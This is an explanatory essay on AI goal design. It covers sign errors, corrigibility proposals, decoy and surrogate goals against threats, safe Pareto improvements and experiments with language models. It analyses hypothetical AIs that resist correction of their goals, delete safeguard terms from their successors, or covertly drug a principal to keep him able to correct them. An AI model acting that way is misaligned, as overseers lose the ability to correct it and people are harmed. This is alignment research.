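The principle also persists in work on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, change it or switch it off. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces a list of design principles from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. Dath ilan is an invented civilisation whose researchers plan how to build a limited AI in case they ever have to do so in a hurry.

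One entry, "Design-space anti-optimization separation", is the separation principle under another name. It is a backup against the same two dangers, a flipped sign and blackmail, in case the other measures on the list fail to prevent them. One of those measures is that the AI should not model other minds in detail, which should keep it from working out what a blackmailer might do.

The list also covers the parts of a task AI, including bounded jobs and boundaries that work by "ruling things in". According to the list, low impact is hard to define. An AI that tried to minimize its impact might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, so that the cure changed less. This failure involves no sign error, and its outcome is no worse than death.

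The most ambitious idea on the list is an AI that understands corrigibility as a single concept, well enough to invent any safeguards its designers forgot. The researchers of dath ilan would not attempt this in a hurry. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes something close to it for real AI models. The model's only overriding goal would be to empower its principal (the person or people it answers to) to guide, correct and control it. It would accept shutdown and changes to its goals, explain its reasoning, and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible.

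Their main concern is loss of human control, but the proposal also keeps V out of the goal, as one of their examples of correct behaviour shows. An agent looking for ways to make money finds a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers, sees no profit in it and leaves it in its journal. When the principal asks why, the agent explains that it does not care about humanitarian value. The principal then tells it to mention such discoveries in future, and it complies.

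A deferential AI would follow an order to grant the mercy that the labelled AI refuses, but it would also follow most other orders. In another of the examples, a principal tells the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that this cannot be undone and suggests disabling the man instead, but kills him when the principal insists. Potham and Harms count this as correct. The same reasoning would apply if a cruel principal asked for something worse than death.

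They want qualified principals, outside oversight, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions no matter who orders them. If those limits were a list of forbidden outcomes inside the AI's goal, they would have the same weakness as the ban on torment. A separate filter whose only function was to stop the AI would be safer.

### What a near miss of deference looks like

If the sign of a deferential goal flips, the AI tries to leave its principal with as little power as possible. Killing the principal achieves this completely, and torture would not reduce the principal's power any further. In the 1,000-unit world, V would probably end at about 0, as with the negated task AI.

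A distorted version of the goal is more worrying, because the agent needs a principal to defer to. Potham and Harms treat the principal's death as one of the worst cases for the agent, since a dead principal cannot correct it. In one of their examples, which they count as a failure, an agent drawing pictures of cats follows its principal out of the room before continuing, to keep them involved. In another, the principal gets drunk every Friday, and the agent considers secretly giving him a drug that would stop him. This would make him better able to correct it, and only its caution about manipulation holds it back. A powerful AI with the same goal and less caution might keep its principal alive, alert and under treatment, even against his wishes. Like the AI that makes people smile by working on their faces, it would have a reason to preserve people and alter them, and it could cause a great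 deal of suffering even though nothing in its goal makes it seek that.

The most serious near miss so far was a formula for corrigibility that Harms proposed and later found would reward an AI for ruining the world. The formula defined a person's power, roughly, as how much better things turn out by that person's values when their actions express those values than when they express some other, randomly chosen set. The AI was to maximise this difference. Potham and Harms cite this earlier work when they suggest rewarding a model according to a formal measure of corrigibility as one possible training method.

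A small case shows why. Suppose that people may have either of two sets of values, v or w, with equal probability. Each set gives +1 to its own favourite outcome, 0 to the other's favourite and −10 to torment. The formula has the AI imagine a person whose real values and whose actions may come from different sets. It then averages over all four ways of drawing the two sets:

- If both draws are the same, the two halves of the formula cancel and the result is 0.
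- If the draws differ, the formula adds the score, by v, of what happens when a person with values w acts as if they had values v. It subtracts the score, also by v, of what happens when that person acts on w. The same holds with v and w exchanged.

An obedient AI always gives people what their actions suggest they want. It scores 1 − 0 = 1 when the draws differ, which happens half the time, so its average is 0.5. An AI that obeys only people whose actions do not match their values, and torments everyone else, scores 1 − (−10) = 11 when the draws differ, so its average is 5.5. Real people's actions usually match their values, so in practice this second AI would torment nearly everyone.

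The formula uses a range of values that people might have instead of a description of V, but the minus sign in front of one term still gives the AI a reason to seek torment. Leaving out the true V does not keep a goal away from the worst outcomes if the goal subtracts something close to V. Harms has discarded the formula. Removing the negative term would stop the AI from benefiting from ruin, but when a person's wishes were unclear, the AI might then gather power for whatever goals most people are likely to have.

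Max Harms still thinks deference is a better target than human values, because people may be able to correct an AI that is nearly deferential. He has become less confident that they could correct it step by step, since a small change to a mind might cause a large change in how readily it accepts correction. Jeremy Gillen, his opponent in *AI Corrigibility Debate: Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, doubts that aiming for deference would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on an early attempt.

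## Adding a meaningless worst outcome to the goal

Some designers may want an AI that pursues V in full, including the parts that identify fates worse than death. A possible safeguard for such an AI is a decoy term, W, which makes some meaningless event count as worse than anything people dread. The AI's goal is then

U = V + W

Yudkowsky's example of the event is a piece of paper with the SHA256 hash of "Nopenopenope" plus 17 written on it. SHA256 is a standard procedure that turns any text into a long, random-looking number, so nobody would write this number by accident. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with such paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky raises the idea mainly to explain why he thinks it fails. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had proposed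 a similar defence against threats in 2016, in unpublished work, and Yudkowsky came up with the idea independently.

### How heavy the decoy has to be

Suppose that in the 1,000-unit world, each sheet of decoy paper uses one unit and is worth 0 under V, and that W subtracts 20,000 if any sheets exist. This penalty is twice the size of V's worst possible score, −10,000. But a negated AI gains nothing from printing more than one sheet, so it spends the other 999 units on torment. V ends at −9,990, only 10 better than without a decoy.

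The result changes if every unit of paper counts −20:

U = f − 10t − 20p

An AI with a negated goal now maximises −f + 10t + 20p. A unit of torment adds 10 to its score and a unit of paper adds 20, so it makes 1,000 units of paper and V ends at 0. If the goal is not negated, the AI makes no paper and puts all 1,000 units into flourishing.

If each unit of paper counts −w, the negated AI prefers paper to torment only when w is more than 10. In general, for every unit of resource the AI controls, W has to lower U by more than the worst thing under V does. For example, if the penalty stopped growing at 5,000, the AI would make 250 units of paper and put the remaining 750 into torment, leaving V at −7,500.

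Real designers would not know how bad torment could be per unit, which this example sets at −10. If a negated AI found a form of torment worth −50 per unit, it would choose that over paper at −20, and V would fall to −50,000. The decoy also has to use the same resources as torment. If 300 of the 1,000 units were computer hardware that could run suffering minds but could not become paper, the negated AI would make 700 units of paper and use the hardware for torment, and V would be −3,000.

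### Errors that miss the decoy

The decoy protects people only if the same error reverses both V and W. The table shows what happens when an error affects only part of U.

| Fault | What the AI maximises | Use of the 1,000 units | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | f − 10t − 20p | 1,000 flourishing | 1,000 |
| Whole of U negated | −f + 10t + 20p | 1,000 decoy paper | 0 |
| V negated, W intact | −f + 10t − 20p | 1,000 torment | −10,000 |
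| Torment part of V negated | f + 10t − 20p | 1,000 torment | −10,000 |
| W dropped, rest negated | −f + 10t | 1,000 torment | −10,000 |
| W negated, V intact | f − 10t + 20p | 1,000 decoy paper | 0 |

If only V changes sign, the AI still avoids the paper and causes as much torment as it would without the decoy. The last row shows a fault that is possible only with W, so the decoy also adds a new way for the AI to kill everyone.

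The GPT-2 accident was a partial error of this kind, because it in effect reversed only the reward. Similarly, if an AI learned V from human labels and programmers added W by hand, a database error that reversed the labels would negate V but leave W unchanged.

Designers could reduce this risk by putting torment and paper in a single term, B = 10t + 20p, and giving the AI the goal f − B. An error that negated B would give f + 10t + 20p, and the AI would make paper. If the AI learns its goal from examples, the labellers could rank worlds full of decoy paper below worlds of torment, so that a database error would reverse both. This would not help if the error were in the code that measures torment.

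### Why the AI might delete the decoy

Yudkowsky himself objects that W lacks reflective consistency, meaning an AI with this goal would choose to rewrite it. Most goals do not have this problem. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* gives the example of Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill them and he doesn't want that now. A paperclip maximiser wants to remain one for the same reason. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, state the general rule that a rational AI should change its utility function only if it expects the change to make it better off, as judged by its current one.

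An AI with the goal U regards the decoy paper as a catastrophe and considers what might cause it. Nobody wants such paper for its own sake, so the likely causes are a sign error in the AI's own goal and an extortioner looking for whatever the AI most wants to avoid. Either would lead to the paper only because W singles it out. If the AI builds a successor without W, a sign error in the successor won't produce the paper, and nobody can use the paper to threaten the successor. The AI therefore leaves W out for much the same reason its designers included it, which is to keep sign errors and extortion from leading to what each considers the worst outcome.

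Suppose the AI is choosing its successor's goal, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a sign error will later reverse that whole goal. The table compares three choices. The last replaces the paper with another meaningless object, platinum spheres, at −20 per unit.

| Successor's goal | Result of a sign error | Expected V | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| V + W | 1,000 decoy paper | 999 | 979 |
| V alone | 1,000 torment | 989 | 989 |
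| V + a new decoy | 1,000 platinum spheres | 999 | 999 |

The designers, judging by V, prefer V + W to V alone by 10 points, while the AI, judging by U, has the opposite preference by the same margin. If the chance of an error is e, the AI gains 1,000e(w − 10) by deleting W. This is positive whenever w is more than 10, so any decoy with enough weight to work also gives the AI a reason to delete it.

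Miller and colleagues expect an AI to rewrite its goal mainly to influence other agents that can at least partly observe it. The possibility of a sign error gives the AI a reason to rewrite its goal even if there are no other agents.

In the table, though, the AI does even better by replacing the decoy than by deleting it. Tobias Baumann raises this possibility in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where his example of a decoy is a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Even a successor with V alone would have the same reason to add a decoy that the designers had. Yudkowsky's argument therefore shows that the AI would not keep this particular decoy, but it might still have one. However, each new decoy would give the AI a reason to replace it in turn, and people would depend on the AI to get every replacement right. If the AI deleted W without replacing it, they would be left with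 the unprotected goal V.

A reader of Yudkowsky's article objects that his preferred solution, leaving the worst outcomes out of the goal, has the same problem, because the AI would change that goal too to guard against sign errors and blackmail. This objection seems less convincing. If death and everything worse all score 0, a sign error is equally bad by the AI's goal whether it leads to paperclips or to torment. The AI might rewrite its goal for other reasons, but it would gain nothing by restoring the distinction between death and worse outcomes.

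### An event that would happen anyway

As a repair, Yudkowsky suggests that W single out an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once even if W did not exist. The AI would then want its successor to keep preventing the event, so it would have a reason to keep W. But it would also spend resources on prevention when nothing had gone wrong. Yudkowsky would therefore weight W so that the AI makes only a small effort to prevent the event and doesn't neglect V.

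He gives no example of such an event, so suppose it is the formation of a rare crystal. Nature will produce 5 units of it outside the AI's 1,000 units, and spending x units on prevention will reduce this to 5/(1 + x). If each unit of crystal counts −w, an AI that is working properly maximises

(1,000 − x) − 5w/(1 + x)

It keeps spending until the next bit of prevention would cost more than it saves, which happens when (1 + x)² = 5w.

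| Weight w | Spent on prevention | V when nothing goes wrong | V if the whole of U is negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 996 | −10,000 |
| 20 | 9 | 991 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 99 | 901 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 999 | 1 | 0 |

A decoy weight of 5 is too small to divert a negated AI from torment. At 200,000, even an AI with no error in its goal devotes almost everything to preventing crystals. A designer willing to give up a tenth of V for the protection could choose any weight from just over 10 to about 2,000.

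How easily the AI can prevent the event matters more than the weight. At a weight of 200,000, the AI would spend only 19 units if each unit halved the remaining crystals.

The AI also has to prefer keeping W to deleting it. With a weight of 20 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a sign error, a successor with W has an expected U of about 960. A successor with V alone has an expected U of about 889, because it lets all 5 units of crystal form. But if nature produced only a tenth of a unit, the figures would be about 977 with W and 987 without it, so the AI would delete W. Roughly, the AI keeps W if it expects more crystals from nature than from its own malfunctions. So if the penalty grows with the amount, the penalized event has to happen on a large enough scale for the AI to keep W.

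The repair also has a loophole. The AI could build a simple machine that prevents crystals and then give its successor V alone. If the machine used the same 9 units and worked equally well, expected U would be about 970, better than the 960 from keeping W. People would again have no protection against a sign error.

### Would the AI spend everything on guarding against the decoy?

Yudkowsky's original paper decoy would not occur naturally, but anyone who knew the code could print it as a prank. If a single sheet counts −20,000, the AI would give up to 200 units of flourishing to remove a 1% chance that someone prints one. It might watch every printer or stop people from using them. If each sheet counts only −20, removing the same chance is worth 0.2 units. The per-unit penalty therefore reduces this problem as well as making the decoy work.

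The AI would still have reason to guard against its own malfunctions, since a sign error could make it produce the paper on an enormous scale. At a weight of 20, such an error takes U from 1,000 to −20,000. That is a loss of 21,000, compared with 11,000 for an AI with V alone, so the decoy gives the AI about twice as much reason to check its own code. Designers would probably welcome that. At a weight of 200,000, however, the loss is about 200 million. Removing a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of error would be worth 200 units of flourishing, and removing a 1 in 100,000 chance would be worth more than all 1,000 units. A very heavy decoy could therefore make the AI neglect people even if the event never happened naturally.

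Baumann recommends a decoy so rare that it makes no difference in ordinary circumstances. To make it rarer, the designers could specify the sphere's temperature as well as its size, or choose a complicated irregular shape. A rare decoy distracts the AI less, but it conflicts with Yudkowsky's repair, which needs an event common enough for the AI to keep trying to prevent it. If the event is rare, the AI has more reason to delete W.

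Baumann also suggests a dormant decoy, which would become part of the AI's goal only after somebody made a threat. This might work against threats, but it would not help with a sign error. If no threat had activated W when the error occurred, the AI would maximise −V and produce 1,000 units of torment.

There is some evidence that decoys can affect behaviour where they shouldn't. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to threats to harm the person the models represented. Both prompting and fine-tuning had strong unwanted side effects in some models, on some tests that didn't involve such threats.

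### Baumann's replies

Baumann does not think Yudkowsky's objection is insurmountable. One of his replies is that the AI could commit itself to keeping its new goal, for instance by valuing the goal's preservation for its own sake. In the 1,000-unit example, the designers could subtract a penalty K from U if the AI ever changed its goal. Replacing the decoy would gain the AI 20 points, so any K above 20 would stop it. The AI would not remove K either, because that would incur the penalty. If a sign error reversed K as well, the AI would gain by rewriting its goal, but would choose a new goal that still led it to make paper, since paper gives it the highest score.

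This answers the objection in principle, but a ban on every change would also rule out good ones. Baumann admits that nobody knows how best to implement such a commitment, and that there may be good reasons, not yet discovered, for changing a goal. If the designers found a mistake in V, for example, the AI would have a reason to resist the correction.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes another way such a rule could backfire. In the scenario, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could give that approval. The surviving AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would prevent something worse.

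Miller and colleagues suggest a narrower restriction, in which an AI that changes its goal also adds a heavy penalty for any later change that its original goal would count as a loss. In their example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that values both objects equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser has accepted both changes voluntarily but now wants to get rid of paperclips. Miller and colleagues argue that it should have added the penalty when it first changed its goal.

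For the decoy, the original goal would be V. Deleting W lowers expected V from 999 to 989, so the penalty would prevent it. Replacing the paper with an equally good decoy leaves expected V at 999, so the AI could still do that. The penalty looks better than a ban on every change, because it blocks the dangerous change and allows the harmless one. But the AI would still resist corrections to V, because it would judge them by the old version.

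Baumann's other reply relies on updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory chooses in advance a policy for every situation it might face, instead of choosing the best action at each moment. An agent with the goal V might see that its best policy includes taking threats against a decoy seriously. It could follow that policy without W in its goal, so there would be no W to delete. DiGiovanni counts the decision to follow this theory as a commitment itself. On that view, designers still have to make the commitment reliable, although the AI no longer needs to value something meaningless.

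The reply works better for threats than for sign errors, because an agent can observe a threat and respond as its policy requires, but it may be unable to observe a sign error. If the error reverses V before the agent chooses its policy, the agent will choose the best policy for −V and produce torment. The decoy would help only if the agent had already adopted a policy of making everyday decisions by V + W, and the error then reversed the whole sum.

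## Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann designed the platinum sphere as a defence against extortion. An extortioner threatens to do something harmful unless it gets what it wants. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the extortioner would otherwise have no interest in the harmful action. It chooses the action only because the victim dislikes it.

An AI that knows what people fear most is a good target for threats. Baumann imagines an AI that controls important financial resources and infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Another AI that wanted those resources could threaten to do whatever would most effectively violate those preferences, such as killing people, even if it had nothing against people.

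Baumann explains his solution with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob threatens to kill her unless she pays. Suppose Alice could make herself care just as strongly about preventing the sphere from being made. Bob could then threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice might still pay, but if she refused and Bob made the sphere, she would still be alive. People can hardly change their goals like this, though he wonders whether fury at flag burning works in a similar way. Designers could give an AI such a goal from the start.

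### When the threatener follows through

In the 1,000-unit world, the AI has 900 units and another agent, which cares only about paperclips, has 100. Suppose this agent demands 300 units and threatens to use its own 100 for torment. If the AI gives in, V is 600. If it refuses, V is 900 when the agent is bluffing and −100 when it isn't. The AI does best to give in whenever it thinks the agent is more than 30% likely to carry out the threat.

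Neither side can read the other perfectly, so some threats end badly. Suppose that the AI pays in 80% of cases, and that when it refuses, the agent backs down half the time. The designers now add a surrogate goal, so that the AI maximises

U = f − 10t − 10s

where s is the number of units that go to platinum spheres. The agent threatens to make spheres instead, and both sides otherwise behave as before.

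| What happens | Share of cases | V without a surrogate goal | V with one | U with one | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI pays | 80% | 600 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| The AI refuses, the agent backs down | 10% | 900 | 900 | 900 | 100 |
| The AI refuses, the agent follows through | 10% | −100 | 900 | −100 | 0 |
| Average | | 560 | 660 | 560 | 330 |

The surrogate goal raises average V by 100, entirely by making carried-out threats harmless. The agent gets as many paperclips as before, so it has no reason to object. But the threats still lower V, which would be 900 if nobody made any. Baumann stresses that a surrogate goal does not stop the victim from losing resources, or a malicious agent from using them to grow stronger.

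A decoy against sign errors has to weigh more than torment, but a surrogate goal should weigh about the same. If each unit of spheres counted −20, the AI would give in whenever it thought the threat had more than a 15% chance of being carried out, and extortion would become more profitable. But with exactly equal weights, the threatener has no reason to choose spheres over torment. DiGiovanni describes surrogate goals that the AI cares about slightly more than the original. At −11 per unit, the AI would start giving in at 27%, instead of 30% at equal weights. That makes it slightly easier to extort, but gives the threatener a reason to choose spheres.

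Oesterheld and colleagues mention that another way to break the tie is to make the AI less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. But if a threatener ignored the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, the AI would be more likely to refuse, and the threatener might then carry out the threat against the original goal.

### What a surrogate goal has to get right

Baumann wants the surrogate goal to affect the AI's behaviour only when someone threatens it, because otherwise the AI would spend its time on something worthless. Basing the goal on a rare object helps, but he considers a dormant goal more elegant, because the AI would then count a sphere as bad only if somebody made it to carry out a threat.

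The dormant version needs a mechanism that recognises serious threats, and Baumann expects this to be quite difficult. The mechanism has to distinguish threats from trade. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries unless the AI pays more may be trying to hurt the AI, or it may have a better offer elsewhere. If the mechanism misses a real threat, the surrogate goal stays inactive and the threatener can target only the original goal.

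A reliable trigger would allow a more ambitious variant, in which the AI strongly wants to avoid an outcome that people would like. In the example, the agent would threaten to use its 100 units for flourishing, and carrying out the threat would bring V to 1,000. Without the trigger, the AI would try to prevent flourishing all the time. Baumann calls this variant particularly brittle.

The surrogate goal also has to be independent of what people care about. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both goals. Even with independent goals, Bob might threaten both to make his threat as large as possible. Baumann therefore prefers a penalty that grows with the size of the sphere to a fixed penalty for any sphere. If the AI lost 1,000 points for the first sphere and nothing for any others, the agent could make one sphere from a single unit and threaten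 to use the other 99 for torment. Carrying out the threat would then leave V at −90, hardly better than without a surrogate goal. When every unit of spheres counts as much as a unit of torment, adding torment does not make the threat larger.

A surrogate goal helps only if the threatener believes the AI has it. If Bob thinks Alice is pretending, he will still threaten to kill her. She still cares about her life and responds as she would have before, so Baumann considers the result no worse than if she had never changed. But once Alice fears the sphere, she has a strong reason to keep her fear secret, so it is easier for her to announce the change before making it.

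In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that a surrogate goal that leaves ordinary behaviour alone is also hard to make credible. People learn what others value largely by watching what they do. Alice avoids danger every day, which is good evidence that she wants to live, but a well-designed surrogate goal gives her nothing to do that would show she has it. She could waste some resources on preventing spheres to prove that she cares. An AI might avoid this waste if its builders made its goals visible to everyone, or if a threatener could run an accurate simulation of it.

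Finally, Baumann wants the change to neither help nor hurt threateners. If making spheres takes fewer resources than inflicting torment, or is legal where murder isn't, the surrogate goal encourages extortion. If it takes more, threateners lose out and may punish the AI to discourage such changes. They would target the original goal, because the AI cares only about that goal when it decides whether to adopt a new one. For the same reason, he suggests adopting a surrogate goal before trying tougher defences, such as a commitment never to give in.

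Neutrality is hard to maintain because costs change. New mining technology might make platinum cheap, or industry might use up the supply. Baumann suggests a rule that chooses a different surrogate goal for each set of circumstances, so that the surrogate is always about as easy to threaten as the original goal. He also considers letting the AI care about whichever surrogate goal it would choose after working out all the details. But threateners can't target a surrogate goal that they can't identify, so they might return to threatening the original.

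More agents make this harder still. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her pressures the whole family. But if each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to create the object one of them dreads pressures only that person, so Bob may prefer to threaten Alice's life. Agents with similar original goals would need surrogate goals that are just as similar, and Baumann does not know how they would coordinate on them. Some agents might also prefer a rarer surrogate goal than the scheme assigned them, hoping to attract fewer threats.

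### The price of not knowing the threatener's costs

Neutrality would be easier if the AI knew exactly how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the case where it doesn't. The victim first decides whether to pay R. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to do damage T. If the threatener always loses by following through, it never has a reason to, so the victim can safely refuse. Baumann therefore gives the threatener a private payoff θ from following through, which may be positive, for example because doing so builds a reputation for toughness. The victim then pays if R is less than T times the probability that θ is at least 0.

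With a surrogate goal, the threatener has two private payoffs, θ_O for carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ_S for one against the surrogate. It chooses the surrogate when θ_S is larger. If p is the probability that it follows through, the surrogate goal saves the victim an average of

p · T · P(θ_S > θ_O)

The victim also loses bargaining power, because it has given the threatener a cheaper option. To measure this loss, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that splits the gains from a deal according to what each side would get without one. Let C be the threatener's cost of following through and α, between 0 and 1, the credibility of the threat. The formula gives a payment of R = α(T − C)/2, so each unit by which the surrogate lowers C raises the payment by α/2. The average loss is

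α · E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2

where E means the expected value. Baumann's example gives the two payoffs independent normal distributions. To put figures on it, take T = 1,000 and p = 0.1 as in the earlier table, set α to 1, and let each payoff have a standard deviation of 100 units.

| Average advantage of spheres for the threatener | Chance that it chooses spheres | Victim's gain | Bargaining loss | Net |
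|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 24% | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| 100 | 76% | 76 | 60 | 16 |
| 300 | 98% | 98 | 150 | −52 |

A surrogate goal that is neutral on average diverts only half the threats. Making it attractive enough to divert nearly all of them creates a bargaining loss larger than the gain. Baumann concludes that the victim cannot have both a high chance of diverting the threat and an arbitrarily small bargaining loss, and that for some values no surrogate goal is worthwhile. However, the damage T affects only the gain. If T were 10,000, the gain in the last row would be 983 against the same loss of 150, so the case for a surrogate goal is strongest when the threatened outcome is worst. The model assumes that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate goal, so doubts would reduce the gain.

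### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer formalized in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off, and a safe one if this is certain however the parties would otherwise have bargained. That certainty matters because people who delegate a negotiation often can't predict how it will go.

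Let Γ be a game, meaning a set of actions for each player and a payoff for each combination of actions. Each player sends a representative, and Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives reach when told to play Γ as well as they can. The players could instead tell them to play Γˢ, which allows only some of the actions and may attach different payoffs to them. If u gives the players' real payoffs, Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ when

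u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

for every player. The representatives try to maximise the payoffs in Γˢ, but the test uses the real ones.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each can demand it or hold back, with or without an army. If only one country is armed, it gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets −5, so both will arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war. The countries would do better to tell their representatives to go unarmed but to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war.

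| Choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the unarmed representatives are told to use | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions from the game would not change how they play. This first assumption rules out going unarmed in the original game. The argument also assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. The first two columns of payoffs are identical, so representatives who would have gone to war will instead both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes stay the same.

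Nobody has to estimate how likely war was. Suppose each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time. War would then have broken out in 1 case in 16, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If war had been certain, the change would have raised each country's payoff by 4.

Each country tells its representative to send the army if the other country does not give a matching instruction. Without this condition, either country could cheat by arming against an unarmed opponent. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that in some games only one player needs to change its representative's instructions, which is closer to the platinum sphere. They acknowledge that the names of actions can influence how people play, and leave such cases out of the theory.

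The countries can make the clash harmless because their representatives pursue false payoffs. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) instead let the players sign a contract and then write down symbolic moves that determine what they must do. The players don't need new goals, but the payoffs have to be real.

One example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, they get −9 each. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing, so the second would never normally do it. Under the contract, each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. When only the first player writes "dare", for example, the second has to concede and the first transfers 3 of the 8 to the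 second, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they get −2 each. This has to remain the worst outcome to preserve the same kind of game, so the contract makes them actually crash in 5 cases out of 12. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such transfers made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods, though the players need an enforceable contract.

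### Would people become more aggressive?

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists a 2021 work by Vojta Kovařík that formalizes objections to surrogate goals. His main objection is that a safe Pareto improvement fully works as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as if nobody had thought of it. He imagines people who send representatives to act for them. After the representatives have left and nobody can change their orders, a fairy appears and offers to replace the worst outcomes with milder ones. Everyone should accept. But people who expect the fairy may send tougher representatives, because conflict would now do them less harm.

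He illustrates this with merchants who send caravans through bandit country. A caravan earns 9 if the bandits leave it alone. If armed bandits demand a share, both sides end up with 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists. Suppose caravans commit to treating unarmed bandits exactly like armed ones, so most bandits leave their weapons at home. Against unarmed bandits, a caravan gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting. If 99% of bandits are unarmed, a caravan that always gives in earns 3.99 on average and one that always resists earns 8.89. Merchants will therefore order their caravans to resist. This is consistent with the commitment, since those caravans would resist armed bandits too.

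If successful strategies gradually spread among merchants and bandits, unarmed robbery becomes common, caravans learn to resist, and the bandits eventually take up farming. Kovařík points out that similar payoffs could describe rangers who keep the forest free of monsters, and the merchants would be worse off if the rangers left. If the bandits can instead commit themselves first, and the merchants know it, the bandits will keep their weapons because that forces the caravans to give in, and nobody will benefit from the safe Pareto improvement.

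Caspar Oesterheld replied that he and Baumann already knew about this assumption, and that it is often more realistic than Kovařík suggests. Two parties could each hire a lawyer and sign a contract to pay them according to the payoffs of the safer game. The lawyers would then earn most by playing that game as well as they could, even if they knew exactly what was going on, and even if a client begged them to take a tougher line. Oesterheld conceded that clients might choose more aggressive lawyers in the first place.

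Kovařík also notes that the parties still have to bargain over which safe Pareto improvement to adopt and then over the outcome within it. Oesterheld considers these limitations rather than objections, just as failing to cure cancer is no objection to the smallpox vaccine. He adds that in some games, especially the kind that inspired surrogate goals, any safe Pareto improvement that leaves no room for a further one makes the worst outcome much better. The distinction is fair, because leftover bargaining does not undo the benefit, whereas a tougher caravan can, by giving the bandits a reason to go back to real weapons.

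Merchants could remove the incentive by making a stronger commitment, that their caravans will be exactly as likely to resist as they would have been if every bandit were armed. Kovařík agrees that this would work, but he doesn't see how people could make such a commitment, since a world without unarmed robbery might differ from theirs in many other ways. He finds it more realistic for a very advanced AI with no serious rivals.

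DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda treats the same problem as unsolved and separates two possible conditions. The weaker one requires that an agent's demands not depend on whether the other side accepts the safe Pareto improvement. The stronger one also requires that the agent demand no more than it would have if it had known the other side would refuse. An agent that demands 60% of a disputed resource from everyone meets the weaker condition, but fails the stronger one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the stronger condition is necessary. If it is, an AI may need to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so that it already wants to avoid the threatened outcome when it decides how much to demand.

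### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. The surrogate goal was to prevent other people from burning their own money. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spend a sum of money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum. A successful method makes the model give in to the second threat exactly as often as the unmodified model gives in to the first.

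They compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to answer threats to burn money as it would answer ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a decision in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals.
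- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

The separate conversations were there to stop the model from reasoning that nobody would be hurt if the threatener merely burned money.

The researchers also had to adjust the ordinary prompts. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made success trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The models' willingness to give in during the experiment therefore depended partly on the prompts.

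In a comparison using 20 answers per scenario, fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure came close, and the single prompt did much worse. The three-step result for GPT-3.5 is unreliable because the model often refused to rewrite threats, leaving usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than using answers from the stronger GPT-4.

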